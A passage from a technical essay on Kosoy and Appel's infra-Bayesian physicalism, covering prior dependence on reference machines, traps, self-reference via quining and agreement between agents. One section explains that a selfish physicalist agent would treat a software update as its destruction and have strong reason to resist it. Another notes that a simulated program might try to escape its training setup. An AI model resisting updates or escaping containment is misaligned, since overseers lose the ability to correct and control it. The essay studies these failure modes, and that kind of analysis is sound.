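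The direct form also needs a language for writing down α. With 100 one-bit programs, α can have up to 2^100 members, so a hypothesis has to describe it by a rule. Kosoy has sketched a language for hypotheses about computations, built from automata (simple machines with a limited number of internal states) connected by wires. One of her examples tests whether a string repeats with period n. A single automaton has to store the whole pattern, so for strings of 0s and 1s it needs at least 2^n states. In her language, n small automata run the test together, and each needs a number of states roughly proportional to n. For n = 20, the single automaton needs more than a million states, while the small ones need something like a thousand in total.

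A prior that penalised each state would give such a pattern almost no probability in the first language but a non-negligible probability in the second. The invariance theorem does not rule out this difference, because it applies only to universal languages. Designers often choose a non-universal language so that an agent can learn its hypotheses efficiently, and then no constant limits how much the choice of language can change a description's length.

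### Complexity relative to the agent's own code

Kosoy and Appel also mention measuring description complexity relative to the agent's own source code. They observe that a selfish physicalist agent behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, but that specifying this prior requires the agent's code, as does translating Cartesian hypotheses into physicalist ones. If the code is complex, an agent using either framework therefore gives very low weight to the other framework's hypotheses and needs a great deal of data to change its mind. When complexity is measured relative to the code, the code adds nothing to the description length, so each framework can express the other's hypotheses with little extra length.

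They proposed this as a way to make Cartesian algorithms reason like physicalists, and did not recommend it as ζ. It would have much the same effect as U′, the machine with the agent's code built in. It would give translated Cartesian hypotheses short descriptions for a physicalist agent. The physical states in such a hypothesis are the agent's own sequences of actions and observations, so "all pixels are black" is again a short condition.

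These hypotheses would still need a bridge rule to predict the agent's observations well. With the earlier figures, the Cartesian version of ordinary physics takes 6,000 bits, while the physicalist version takes 1,000 bits plus a general rule that links physical processes to programs. If the general rule is much shorter than 5,000 bits, the physicalist version keeps a large advantage. If it is about 5,000 bits, the agent gives both versions substantial weight.

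### Mixing hypotheses with different state spaces

In the original theory, every hypothesis has its own Φ, and the agent transforms the hypotheses before averaging them to avoid losing information about which programs run. In the earlier example, a physical bit equals a program's output under hypothesis Θ₁ and its opposite under Θ₂.

How much information the agent would lose by averaging first depends on the weights of Θ₁ and Θ₂, which are p and 1 − p. In state 0, some of the total weight may leave both outputs open. Substituting output 0 everywhere moves this weight to a pair that only Θ₁ allows, so it can be at most p. Substituting output 1 moves it to a pair that only Θ₂ allows, so it can be at most 1 − p. The weight is therefore at most min(p, 1 − p), and the same bound holds in state 1. Across both states, the probability that the program doesn't run can be as high as 2 · min(p, 1 −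 p).

| Difference in length between Θ₁ and Θ₂ | Weights | Maximum probability of not running, if the agent averages first | The same, if it transforms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 bit | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 1,024/1,025 and 1/1,025 | about 0.002 | 0 |

Averaging first would therefore make the conclusion about which programs run depend on the reference machine, whereas the machine affects only the weights if the agent transforms first. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent can also average first if it keeps the state spaces disjoint, which amounts to labeling every state with the hypothesis it belongs to. A physical bit of 1 under Θ₁ then counts as a different state from a physical bit of 1 under Θ₂, and no information is lost.

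This does not prevent mixing within a single hypothesis. A short hypothesis could include a coin flip that makes the physical bit equal to the program's output on heads and opposite to it on tails. If the state includes the result of the flip, the world runs the program. If the state omits it, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the output, and the world need not run the program. An agent that sees only the bit cannot distinguish the hypothesis that omits the result from an equal mixture of Θ₁ and Θ₂ in the prior, even though the two differ on whether the program runs.

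### Which programs belong in R

The designer's choice of R can also change which programs a world runs. Suppose programs P and Q each output 0 or 1, and a physical bit is 1 exactly when their outputs differ. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about both outputs.

| How the designer treats Q | What the physical state settles | Does the world run P? |
|---|---|---|
| Q is in R | Whether P and Q agree | No, although P's output follows once someone fills in Q's |
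| Q's output is part of the physical state | The output of P | Yes |
| The designer leaves Q out altogether | Nothing about P | Not necessarily |

This example illustrates the comparison that Kosoy and Appel prove in general. In their version, the first case includes Q's actual output, so it is at least as informative as the second. Now let P be G with a particular input. The world records the agent's choice in a form that one can decode only with Q's output. Whether the agent finds itself in this world therefore depends on how the designer treats Q, even though Q may have nothing to do with the agent.

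Programs that are definable from others cause no such trouble. If a hypothesis gives Q's output as a function of P's, for instance as its opposite, the designer can drop Q from R, apply the bridge transform and compute Q's output afterwards. Kosoy and Appel prove that this gives the same result as keeping Q in R, but only if the hypothesis contains the function. An agent with limited computing power may not know that two long programs always agree, and the proof does not cover a hypothesis that treats them as independent.

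A designer might avoid selecting programs by including every program, but R is then infinite. In that case, Kosoy admits only substitutions in which each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones. The underlying structure, which she calls a profinite field space, consists of a possibly infinite set of indices and a finite set of possible values for each index. Here the indices are the programs and the values are their possible outputs.

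Requiring each new output to depend on only finitely many old ones is equivalent to continuity in the usual topology on such a space. Requiring each old output to affect only finitely many new ones is a further restriction. For example, a map that gives every program the output of program 1 is continuous, because each new output depends on a single old one, but it is not admissible, because the old output of program 1 affects infinitely many new ones. For a finite R, every map meets both conditions, which agrees with the original definition.

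Listing the programs in a different order is always admissible, but some other changes of notation are not. Suppose every program outputs one bit, and a designer records the output of program 1 directly but records for every other program only whether its output matches that of program 1. This record loses no information, but changing only its first entry changes the actual outputs of infinitely many programs. The two ways of recording the outputs therefore allow different substitutions and could lead to different conclusions about which programs run. If program 1 were G with some input, the designer would have given the agent a special role in the structure of Γ before choosing any reference machine.

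The bridge transform can also be discontinuous when the set of physical states is infinite. Suppose the physical state is 0 if a program outputs 0 and 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n, the state reveals the output, so the world runs the program. In the limit as n grows, the two states coincide and the world need not run the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that for finite sets, a small change in a hypothesis makes only a small change in its bridge transform. An agent that approximates its hypotheses has no such guarantee with infinite sets, although Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker form of continuity to survive.

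### Traps and the limits of physical learning

Bias in the prior would matter less if observations reliably corrected it, as the standard reply to language dependence assumes. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2018), Kosoy proved that forecasts can converge to a true hypothesis even if it leaves parts of the world unspecified. This convergence is weaker than in the Bayesian case. It is defined by how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another, so two forecasts can count as close even if they disagree about the probability of an exact outcome.

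The result is about an observer who only makes predictions, but an agent can also take actions that it cannot undo. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) calls irreversible changes "traps" and gives an example with two environments. In the first, action A leads permanently to one level of reward and action B to another. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent gets its first informative observation only after it has made the permanent choice. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step. After 1,000 steps, an agent that chose wrongly is 1,000 behind one that knew the environment. Choosing at random loses 500 on average in either environment, and any other method loses at least that much on average in one of them.

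A Bayesian agent therefore takes the action that is rewarded in whichever environment its prior makes more probable. If the first environment's description is one bit shorter than the second's on U but one bit longer on another machine, agents whose priors use these two machines take opposite actions. Both agents soon learn which environment they are in, but the one that chose wrongly cannot correct its mistake.

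A trap can also prevent a test. Suppose the agent could destroy its only camera at a loss of 1, and that this would prevent the change in electromagnetism that the exception for G predicts. On U′, the exception has a probability of about 2^(−40). An agent that expected the change to cause a loss of more than 2^40, or about a trillion, would destroy the camera. No one could then cover the camera and show the agent that nothing happens. On U, the probability is so low that the agent would keep the camera unless the loss were unimaginably large.

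Kosoy concludes that an agent can't in general learn hypotheses about the physical universe, because of traps. Learning about computable mathematics is different. With enough computing resources, an agent can run programs and see what they output, and a wrong guess about a program does no lasting harm as long as running it has no important side effects. She therefore proposes that the agent learn mathematics and use what it has learned to plan according to a fixed physical prior. (In her proposal, separate modules do the learning and the acting.)

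The guarantee she wants for such an agent compares its expected loss with that of the best available policy. Both expectations combine the same hypothesis about mathematics with the same physical prior, and the difference should shrink towards zero as the agent gets more time to compute. The allowed difference may depend on the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis, which is again measured relative to a language. But the guarantee does not measure how far the physical prior is from the truth. An agent whose physical prior overrates the exception for G can fully meet the guarantee, and more computing time only makes it better at working out which policy is best under that prior.

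The agent still responds to observations, since a policy can prescribe different actions for different histories. If someone covers the camera and nothing happens, the refuted exception has little effect on what the agent does next. Most of the bias might disappear this way in a world without traps, but if there are traps, the agent may have to make an irreversible decision first. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when traps are possible, it is also NP-hard to approximate the best policy for a given prior, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

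Scoring agents does not reveal the bias if the score uses the same prior. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's "physicalist intelligence" by how often a policy drawn at random from a baseline distribution does at least as well as the agent. If 1 in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits. They suggest simplicity priors for both ζ and the baseline, so the score depends on a reference machine in two places. An older measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which AIXI maximises, has a similar dependence, and Kosoy notes in the overview that no useful theorem limits that dependence. With a prior based on U′, an agent that destroys its camera to protect electromagnetism could score higher than one that leaves the camera alone.

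## The agent's designation of its own source code

A designer can specify the prior and the bridge transform without mentioning the agent. But to choose an action, an agent must know which outputs are its own. The theory uses G to identify those outputs, and G appears in two places, both after the bridge transform.

Every physicalist agent needs G to evaluate a policy π, because the agent keeps only the contributions in which G acts as π prescribes. Kosoy and Appel call the result a counterfactual. The agent treats the output of every other program as a fact it can learn or guess but not choose.

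A selfish agent also needs G for its loss function. An agent that wants Alice to be happy can define its loss in terms of the program that represents Alice, and any other agent could adopt this function unchanged. If the agent wants itself to be happy, its loss function has to refer to G, and another agent that copied the function would be working for the first agent's happiness instead of its own.

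### A red room and a green room

Suppose an agent is about to enter a room that is either red or green. Once it sees the colour, it lifts its left or right hand. (This example leaves out the formal theory's opening move, which comes before the first observation.) G maps each colour to a hand, so there are four computational universes. LR is the one in which G maps red to the left hand and green to the right, and LL, RL and RR are named in the same way.

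The agent predicts what it will see by checking, for each colour, whether the physical state depends on G's answer. The table shows the results of this test for four hypotheses, assuming that LR is the actual computational universe.

| Hypothesis | Physical state | Universes left open | Probability that G runs on red | Probability that G runs on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red room | Left hand up | LL, LR | 1 | 0 |
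| A coin decides the colour of the one room | Red with left hand up, or green with right hand up | LL, LR if red; LR, RR if green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two rooms, each with a machine that runs G | Left hand up in the red room, right hand up in the green one | LR | 1 | 1 |
| One red room with a puppet that lifts a hand at random | Either hand up | All four | 0 | 0 |

Under the original bridge transform, any program might be running, so these are the lowest probabilities each hypothesis allows. They are exact under the conservative version. The last row shows that for a hypothesis with red walls to predict that the agent will see red, something in the world must also depend on how G responds to red.

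The probability that G runs also depends on the level of detail in the hypothesis. Suppose a motor fault makes the wrong hand go up one time in five. If the hypothesis describes only the hands, the probabilities of left and right are 0.8 and 0.2 for one answer, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the other. The two distributions overlap by 0.4, so the probability that G does not run on red can be as high as 0.4. If the hypothesis also describes the memory chip that stores G's answer, the overlap disappears and G certainly runs.

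For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel start from an ordinary loss function L on complete histories and define

L\_phys(y, α) = min max L(d).

The minimum is over the histories on which the world runs G, each with the action G takes, and the maximum is over the complete histories d that continue them. The agent therefore counts only the loss of its best-off copy. If that copy's history ends early, the agent assumes the worst continuation.

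Suppose the loss in the red room is 0.2 for the left hand and 0.6 for the right, and in the green room 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right (these values are invented). If a coin decides the colour, lifting the left hand for red and the right for green has an expected loss of 0.25, while always lifting the left has an expected loss of 0.45. In the two-room world, both policies have a loss of 0.2, because only the copy in the red room counts. An agent that is sure it lives in the two-room world therefore has no reason to lift the right hand in the green room. Ogren's 2025 revision, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, allows other loss functions for an agent with several copies. If the agent averages over the two rooms, for example, the two policies again have losses of 0.25 and 0.45.

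### Which memories count

Someone could run G on a history that never took place, for example by starting it with a false record of seeing a red room, lifting its left hand and then hearing a bell. Kosoy and Appel's "fair" counterfactual determines whether the policy under evaluation also controls what G does in such cases.

For a given pair (y, α), a history h counts as a real memory if it meets two conditions:

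1. For every earlier point g at which h records an action a, G returns a on g in every member of α.
2. Some complete history that continues h is consistent with y.

The counterfactual for π keeps the pairs in which G(h) = π(h) for every history h that counts. A simpler version, which Kosoy and Appel call naive, requires this equality for all histories.

The first condition requires that the world ran G at each earlier step and got the result recorded in the memory. The technician's file fails this condition if nobody ever ran G on "red", because α then contains universes in which G would have lifted the right hand. It also fails if G ran on "red" but lifted its right hand. The condition does not require the world to run G on h itself. An agent's first choice has no earlier steps, so the policy always controls it, even in a world that does not run G.

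The second condition concerns the computer that the agent can use to run other programs. If the agent asks for 7 × 9 and the computer returns 64, no continuation of that history is consistent with a universe in which the product is 63. The policy doesn't control what G does after such a report.

Both exclusions make learning possible. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two worlds. In the field world, it lives through 100 steps and then pulls a lever, with a loss of 0 for left and 1 for right. In the laboratory world, it never lives through these steps, but a technician starts G with a file that records the same 100 steps, and the losses are reversed. Under the naive counterfactual, the policy controls the lever in both worlds, so left and right each have an expected loss of 0.5. The agent can't learn which way to pull the lever from its 100 observations, because the laboratory world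 contains the same record.

Under the fair counterfactual, the file in the laboratory world is not a real memory. The policy does not control what G does with it, so the agent assumes a loss of 1 there whatever it plans. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for pulling left and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for pulling right. The agent pulls left, as it would if it trusted its memory. The same reasoning applies to a computer that might be returning false results.

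Kosoy told Filan that this continuity is logical rather than physical. An agent that goes to sleep and wakes up with the same sequence of actions and observations keeps its continuity. The definition also allows the earlier steps to happen elsewhere, so the rule excludes a machine with an artificial past only if nobody has lived through that past. If the laboratory world is so large that G really lives through the 100 steps on another planet, the file counts as a real memory, and the policy controls both machines.

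Kosoy and Appel called the definition tentative because they had only one result to support it. They showed that a policy's evaluation does not depend on what the policy prescribes for memories that contradict it. Suppose h counts as a real memory and records action a at an earlier point g. Then g also counts, because it meets the same conditions with fewer steps to check. The counterfactual therefore requires G(g) = π(g), and the first condition requires G(g) = a, so π(g) = a. Every real memory thus agrees with the policy, so what the policy prescribes for any other memory does not affect its evaluation.

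This rule does little to help an agent whose memory someone has altered. The policy still specifies an action for the false history, but the agent chose that action as if the history were true. The formal guarantees in Ogren's revision still assume an uncorrupted memory. The rule also treats G differently from all other programs. If someone starts another program with a false history, that program's response is one of the facts the agent may try to predict.

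### Pointing by location and pointing by program

A Cartesian theory identifies the agent by giving its location. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides a complete theory into two programs, q and s. Program q generates the whole universe as a string of bits. Program s extracts from that string what one observer sees, so it has to specify where the observer is and how its senses work. Among the pairs that reproduce everything the observer has seen so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length, Length(q) + Length(s).

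The location itself takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so if s lists them by date of creation, it can pick out the Sun with an index of about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111. By comparison, he guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that (16,000 bits) in its shortest form. However, the 111 bits cover only the indices, and s also needs a procedure for recognising stars and people in the raw data and a description of the observer's senses, which make up most of a bridge rule's length.

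Hutter has a good reason to include s in the total. Writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. A very short program prints this string, so if s were not counted, the program would be an excellent theory of everything. But s has to locate our universe in the string, which takes about as many bits as the record itself. Counting s therefore rules out this theory and others that succeed only by containing everything.

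A physicalist agent dismisses the same theory without using a location. The string's digits are the same whatever G outputs, so this world doesn't have to run G, and the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect its loss there. A universe that runs every possible program does run G, on every input, but Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence too, because everything the agent might experience happens whatever it does. They note an exception for contrived loss functions that depend only on the agent's actions. For example, an agent that dislikes lifting its left hand can still reduce its loss in a world where every possible experience occurs.

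The length of s differs between theories, so it can change their ranking. Hutter compares the geocentric and heliocentric models of the planets. The heliocentric model has a simpler q, but its s must convert positions relative to the Sun into what an astronomer sees from the Earth. If both models are perfectly accurate, the heliocentric one ranks higher only if it saves more bits in q than it adds in s. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that q and s take 900 and 50 bits in the geocentric model, and 700 and 300 in the heliocentric one. The geocentric model is then shorter, at 950 bits against 1,000. The real geocentric model also made worse predictions, and Hutter includes the bits needed to correct them in its length, which makes the heliocentric model clearly better.

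A physicalist agent would compare 900 bits with 700, leaving out the general rule that links physical processes to programs because both hypotheses need it. The agent's designer supplies G once, outside all the hypotheses, so the length of G does not affect their ranking, assuming the reference machine does not make G artificially short to encode. G may take a million bits and the indices only 111, but a length can favour one hypothesis over another only if it varies between them.

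Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent has to hard-code into its hypothesis that it is this agent and not another agent or a random clump of dust in outer space. A physicalist agent knows from the start that it runs G. The two methods also identify different things as the agent when it has copies or when someone changes its software.

| Situation | Location, as in Hutter's s | Program, as in G |
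|---|---|---|
| Two machines run the agent's code on the same input | Picks out one, with one extra bit to say which | Picks out both |
| Engineers replace the agent's software | Still picks out the same machine | No longer picks out that machine if its answers now differ from G's |
| The world contains no copy of the agent | May pick out something else that yields the right observations | Picks out nothing, so the hypothesis has little influence |

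The middle row matters most to a selfish agent. Kosoy told Filan that modifying an agent can be seen as a special case of destroying it. Under the original theory, a selfish agent treats its own death as the worst outcome, so it would have a strong reason to resist a software update. If the designer had defined the agent by its location, the machine would still count as the same agent after the update.

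### How a program can refer to itself

G has to consult its own text to work out which computations to look for. One might expect an infinite regress, in which the program contains a copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on. Quining avoids the regress. A quine is a program that prints its own text, and an English version is the instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

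Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it exactly. The quoted part describes the instruction, and the instruction says how to rebuild the whole from the quoted part, so neither part has to contain the whole. A program can use the same method to reconstruct its text in memory and calculate with it instead of printing it. This gives the agent its source code but not the contents of its registers or the voltages in its circuits. The source code is enough for the physicalist theory, which is concerned with a computation, not a particular object.

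Self-reference complicates the idea of a perfect physicalist agent. Such an agent would have to follow the policy that is best by a standard that depends on G, and it is not obvious that any program, or even any uncomputable agent, can do so. Kosoy and Appel expect that a computable agent can come as close as desired. It would reconstruct G by quining and search through policies until it found one whose loss was within some small ε of the lowest possible.

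Self-referential definitions also usually have several solutions. "The program that reads its own text and chooses the best policy for it" describes many programs, which may differ only in a comment or the name of a variable. Since each looks for its own text in the world, two of them can act differently in the same situation.

For example, suppose a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if the program G₁ would take only that box, and leaves it empty if G₁ would also take a glass box containing $1,000. When G₁ faces this choice, its output determines what is in the closed box. Taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so G₁ takes only the closed box. Now suppose G₂, which uses the same decision procedure but has an extra comment in its text, faces the same two boxes. The predictor consulted G₁, so unless G₂'s hypotheses link its output to G₁'s, G₂ treats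 the contents as a fact it doesn't control. It therefore takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000.

The advice "act as a physicalist agent would" is therefore ambiguous here. Kosoy accepts that the theory's prescriptions can be multi-valued and suggests that this may even help. In some known puzzles, one version of a physicalist agent does worse than an agent that considers only what its actions cause, but a version with a different text might do just as well. This conjecture gives no rule for choosing the text. A designer who knows that the predictor consults G₁ can deploy G₂, but a predictor that learns of the change can consult G₂ instead. Deploying a particular program removes the ambiguity, because that program has only one text.

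### Agents that do not know their code

People don't know their own source code, if they have any. Kosoy's reply depends on how the theory is used. If a person wants advice, the theory can describe a procedure that gets its own text by quining. The person carries out this procedure with her own prior and goals, in effect running a physicalist agent inside herself. If an observer wants to measure how well some agent acts by physicalist standards, only the observer needs to know the agent's code.

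For someone seeking advice, "itself" now refers to the procedure, which is the program G, rather than to the person who carries it out. Suppose she works through the procedure for an hour each morning. The world runs G on the inputs she gives it during that hour, so her toothache in the afternoon is an input to G only if she reports it. A selfish loss defined by G would therefore leave out most of her life. To get advice that serves her own interests, she would have to define the loss by some other program that represents her. She doesn't know the text of that program, and quining doesn't supply it, because it gives the procedure knowledge only of its own code.

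AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite text to look for. Kosoy told Filan that an agent like AIXI might get around this if it had access to a computer with a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any given program stops. Such a computer could run AIXI as a short program, and the agent could use the text of that program to define physicalist hypotheses about itself.

### Different programs with the same policy

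Two programs can have different texts and still return the same action for every history. This raises the question of whether an agent looking for G has found itself if the world contains a machine that runs an equivalent program, Q.

According to Kosoy, if two programs are logically equivalent, the world runs one exactly when it runs the other. This follows from the substitution test if the hypothesis contains the equivalence. For example, G and Q might each return 0 or 1 on a single input, with the hypothesis allowing only the universes 00 and 11, in which they agree. The set α then can't contain 01 or 10, because substituting either would produce a contribution that the hypothesis excludes. If the physical state settles that Q returns 0, α can contain only 00, so the state also settles that G returns 0.

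However, an agent that doesn't know that G and Q are equivalent may use a hypothesis that also allows 01 and 10. A state that records Q's answer then doesn't determine G's answer, so the agent fails to recognise a machine that behaves exactly as it does. This can happen even on the agent's own computer, because the processor runs machine code compiled from G. To find itself there, the agent needs hypotheses in which the compiled program gives the same answers as G.

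### Learning with a simulator and a controller

Kosoy's proposal for an agent that learns mathematics but keeps a fixed physical prior identifies the agent more elaborately. The agent consists of three programs. During training, a Learner sends computations to a Simulator and receives the results. The Learner then writes a program for a Controller, which runs that program during deployment and handles all contact with the outside world.

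For earlier stages of training, the counterfactual now requires the Learner's code to have given the outputs that its training history implies. For the current stage, it imposes the policy only on the combined behaviour of the Learner, Simulator and Controller. If someone runs the Learner alone and tells it that 7 × 9 is 64, the policy doesn't determine what that copy does.

Kosoy gives a reason for including each connection. The Learner can learn from the Simulator's reports only if it can assume they are true, which rules out copies connected to a false simulator. Without the right Controller, the Learner's output has no fixed meaning, since the same program might steer a robot in one machine and delete files in another. Judging the three modules by their combined behaviour also lets the agent ignore the side effects of its experiments, such as the heat they produce or the suffering of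 a person it simulates in detail. If it counted every side effect, it could not experiment freely enough to learn.

She acknowledges that ignoring side effects could be dangerous. Her partial answer is that the Learner receives no observations of the outside world during training, so a harmful program running in the Simulator would struggle to learn how to attack anything outside. She also argues that the exclusion is fair because an agent should be judged by its decisions, not by the thought process behind them.

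Although the number of copies makes no difference to whether a program runs, it matters here because the Learner may choose its tests at random. If it always tested the same cases, a worst-case environment could misbehave in exactly those cases. Suppose the Learner chooses a harmful test with a probability of 0.001 and the world contains a billion copies of it. About a million of them will run the harmful test. Kosoy therefore lets the agent's policy receive the score of a similar policy, with a penalty equal to the distance between them. A policy that never runs the harmful test but is otherwise the same is at a distance of 0.001, so the agent's score is at most 0.001 worse than that policy's.

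Kosoy's standard also accounts for the probability that the agent exists. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, the agent exists with a probability of 0.001, and the guarantee allows an average excess loss of 0.02. The agent could then act as badly as possible wherever it exists and still meet the guarantee, because this would add at most 0.001 to the average. Kosoy multiplies the allowed excess loss by the probability that at least one copy exists that has followed the policy so far. The limit becomes 0.00002, so the agent has to perform well in the worlds that contain it.

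To identify this agent, the designer has to supply three programs and a description of how they connect. The physical hypotheses still don't mention the agent, but the standard for judging its policy refers to the agent in more detail than the fair counterfactual did.

### Transcartesian agents

Kosoy has also considered an agent that gives a special place to its user rather than to itself. She and Appel had suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, and she points out that people took centuries to accept that they have no special place in the universe. This is a problem for Physicalist Superimitation, her proposal for AI systems that act on their users' goals, because the proposal models the user as a physicalist agent. She therefore describes a "transcartesian" agent, which treats itself as an ordinary part of the world but its user as a Cartesian observer.

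Each of its hypotheses includes a map from physical states to the user's sequence of actions and observations. The designer supplies G₀, the user's source code, and the hypothesis may assign probability only to cases in which G₀ computes the actions in that sequence. The loss can be any function of the user's history, so it doesn't have to obey the monotonicity principle. Ogren's revision frees every agent from that principle, but the map is still useful there because it can select one copy of the user when the world contains several. Kosoy and Appel had suggested that a Cartesian agent in a physical universe might need something similar to predict which of its copies it will turn out to be.

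This method combines pointing by location with pointing by program. The map gives the user's location within each hypothesis, and G₀, supplied from outside, serves as a check. A map that picks out a clump of dust fails unless the dust's supposed actions match what G₀ would do. But the map is a bridge rule, and its length counts towards the complexity of the hypothesis. With the invented figures from the camera example, the complexity of ordinary physics rises from 1,000 bits back to 6,000.

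The covered-camera error can then return with the user's eyes in place of the camera, since an exception that applies when the user sees only black might again add as little as 10 bits. Kosoy acknowledges that a transcartesian agent can come to believe strange hypotheses, such as that the user lives in a simulation, but she does not consider this a failure of alignment because the same hypothesis would also convince the user. This defence requires the user to have the same bias to the same degree. Most people are confident that closing their eyes doesn't change the laws of physics, and an AI system that assigned a probability of one in a thousand to such a change would be reasoning worse than its user.

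## Whether agents with different vantage points would agree

If a theory treats no vantage point as special, two agents in the same universe with the same evidence should reach the same beliefs. Agreement is therefore a useful test for self-privilege, but not a complete one, because agents can share assumptions that aren't impartial. For example, two agents that both use U′, the machine with G built in, will agree that covering G's camera is unusually risky, even if only one of them is G. Lasting disagreement means that the agents started from different assumptions.

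### Whether manifest facts are objective

Physicalist agents need to agree on which programs the world runs, because their loss functions depend on it. An AI system that copied its user's loss function exactly would still pursue different outcomes if the two disagreed about which programs were running. Kosoy and Appel noticed one way such a disagreement could arise. If a hypothesis allows only computational universes in which some fact F holds, the bridge transform makes F manifest, whatever the physical world is like.

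This follows from the substitution test. Suppose a contribution in the transform puts weight on a physical state x and a set α that contains the universe y′. Replacing the actual universe with y′ must give a contribution that the hypothesis allows, so the hypothesis must allow y′ in state x. The hypothesis therefore allows every universe in α. If F holds in every universe the hypothesis allows, it holds throughout α.

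Two agents who accept the same physics and differ only in their arithmetic can disagree about whether a computation is running. For example, agents A and B might both describe a world in which nothing seems to depend on 7 × 9. A knows that the product is 63, and its hypothesis allows no other value. B hasn't worked it out and allows both 63 and 64. In A's transform, every member of α has the product 63, so the multiplication counts as running. In B's, α can contain both values, so the multiplication may not be running. Under Ogren's conservative version, B is certain that it isn't.

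Kosoy and Appel reply that such a description leaves out A. A is part of the physical universe, so once A has learned the product, the universe contains a record of it. If B knows that A is a rational physicalist, B must accept that whatever A learns becomes manifest. They offer this as a possible sense in which manifest facts are objective and leave the formal theory to future work.

The reply works when A's belief depends on the fact. Suppose A multiplied the numbers on paper, and B thinks A writes down the correct one of the two values 95 percent of the time. In B's hypothesis, the paper reads 63 with probability 0.95 if the product is 63, and with probability 0.05 if it is 64. The total variation distance between these distributions is 0.9, so B concludes that the multiplication runs with probability at least 0.9. B can reach this conclusion without knowing the product, as long as its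 hypothesis is detailed enough to describe the paper.

The reply fails when a belief has no such connection to the fact. Suppose A's designer guessed a distant digit of π that nobody has computed and allowed A only hypotheses with that value. A's memory would be the same whatever the digit was, so B finds nothing in A that depends on it. A therefore regards the digit as manifest and B does not, even if the guess is right. Two physicalist agents can expect to agree on mathematics that someone has worked out, but not on what a designer has merely written into a prior.

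### Aumann's theorem and the physicalist conjecture

The best-known result about agreement, a theorem Robert Aumann published in 1976, concerns two Bayesian reasoners who have the same prior but may have seen different evidence. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both reasoners know the two probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

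Suppose a dealer draws a card at random from four numbered 1 to 4, and two players estimate the probability that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is 4. The card is 1, so Ann says 1/2 and Bob says 1/3. Ann learns from Bob's answer that the card isn't 4, which doesn't change her estimate. But if the card had been 3, she would now know it and say 0. When she repeats 1/2, Bob can therefore rule out 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

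The result depends on the common prior. Suppose Bob instead starts with a probability of 1/2 for card 1 and 1/6 for each of the others. After the same exchange, both players know that the card is 1 or 2 and have nothing left to tell each other, but Ann gives card 1 a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 3/4.

Kosoy told Filan that Cartesian agents do not really share a prior, because each agent's prior describes the world from its own point of view. She conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would satisfy some version of Aumann's theorem, because they do not privilege their own points of view. Elsewhere she has called this a suspicion, with neither a proof nor a precise statement. Nobody appears to have proved it since.

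The theorem is hard even to state for physicalist agents because they don't update their probabilities as Ann and Bob do. A physicalist agent evaluates whole policies against a fixed prior, and its hypotheses are sets of distributions, so the first step is to define what the agents would agree on. One candidate is how strongly each hypothesis influences their choices. The agents would also need the same set of programs, R, and the same prior, ζ. They can share a prior because physicalism removes the agent's own observations from the hypotheses, but two designers may still choose different priors.

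Agents may also disagree because each one locates itself by finding where its own code runs. Suppose an AI system and its user have talked for an hour, and consider two possible worlds, one containing both of them and one containing only the AI, which receives fabricated messages. If the prior gives these worlds equal weight, the AI has to take both seriously. The user gives little weight to the second, because it doesn't run the user's code. Neither has made a mistake, since the user's existence is evidence that the AI cannot check. An agreement theorem would have to assume that both agents know they both exist, or show that worlds with fabricated messages have negligible weight.

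### How far apart two reference machines can leave them

Agents that share all their evidence can still disagree if they measure simplicity on different machines. A short calculation limits how much. Let a be the most bits that moving from V to U can add to any description, and let b be the most that moving from U to V can add. On U, the simplicity prior gives h₁ over h₂ log-odds of K_U(h₂) − K_U(h₁), in bits. Subtracting the corresponding log-odds on V gives

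[K_U(h₂) − K_V(h₂)] − [K_U(h₁) − K_V(h₁)].

Each bracket lies between −b and a, so the whole expression lies between −(a + b) and a + b. The log-odds of any two hypotheses can therefore differ by up to the sum of the two compiler constants.

Shared evidence never reduces this difference, because Bayes' rule adds the same amount to both agents' log-odds. Their probabilities can still converge. Suppose one agent starts with even odds and the other with odds of 2^20 to 1 against h₁. After 100 bits of evidence for h₁, the agents give it odds of 2^100 to 1 and 2^80 to 1, and hardly any decision would depend on which figure is right. But if h₁ and h₂ have predicted the same observations so far, the agents' probabilities remain as far apart as at the start.

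Two agents can come close to the limit if each uses a machine with its own code built in. Let G₁ and G₂ be unrelated programs of a million bits each. The table shows how many bits the covered-camera exceptions add to ordinary physics.

| The fine-structure constant changes when... | Extra bits for agent 1 | Extra bits for agent 2 | Extra bits on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ sees only black | 40 | 1,000,040 | 1,000,040 |
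| G₂ sees only black | 1,000,040 | 40 | 1,000,040 |

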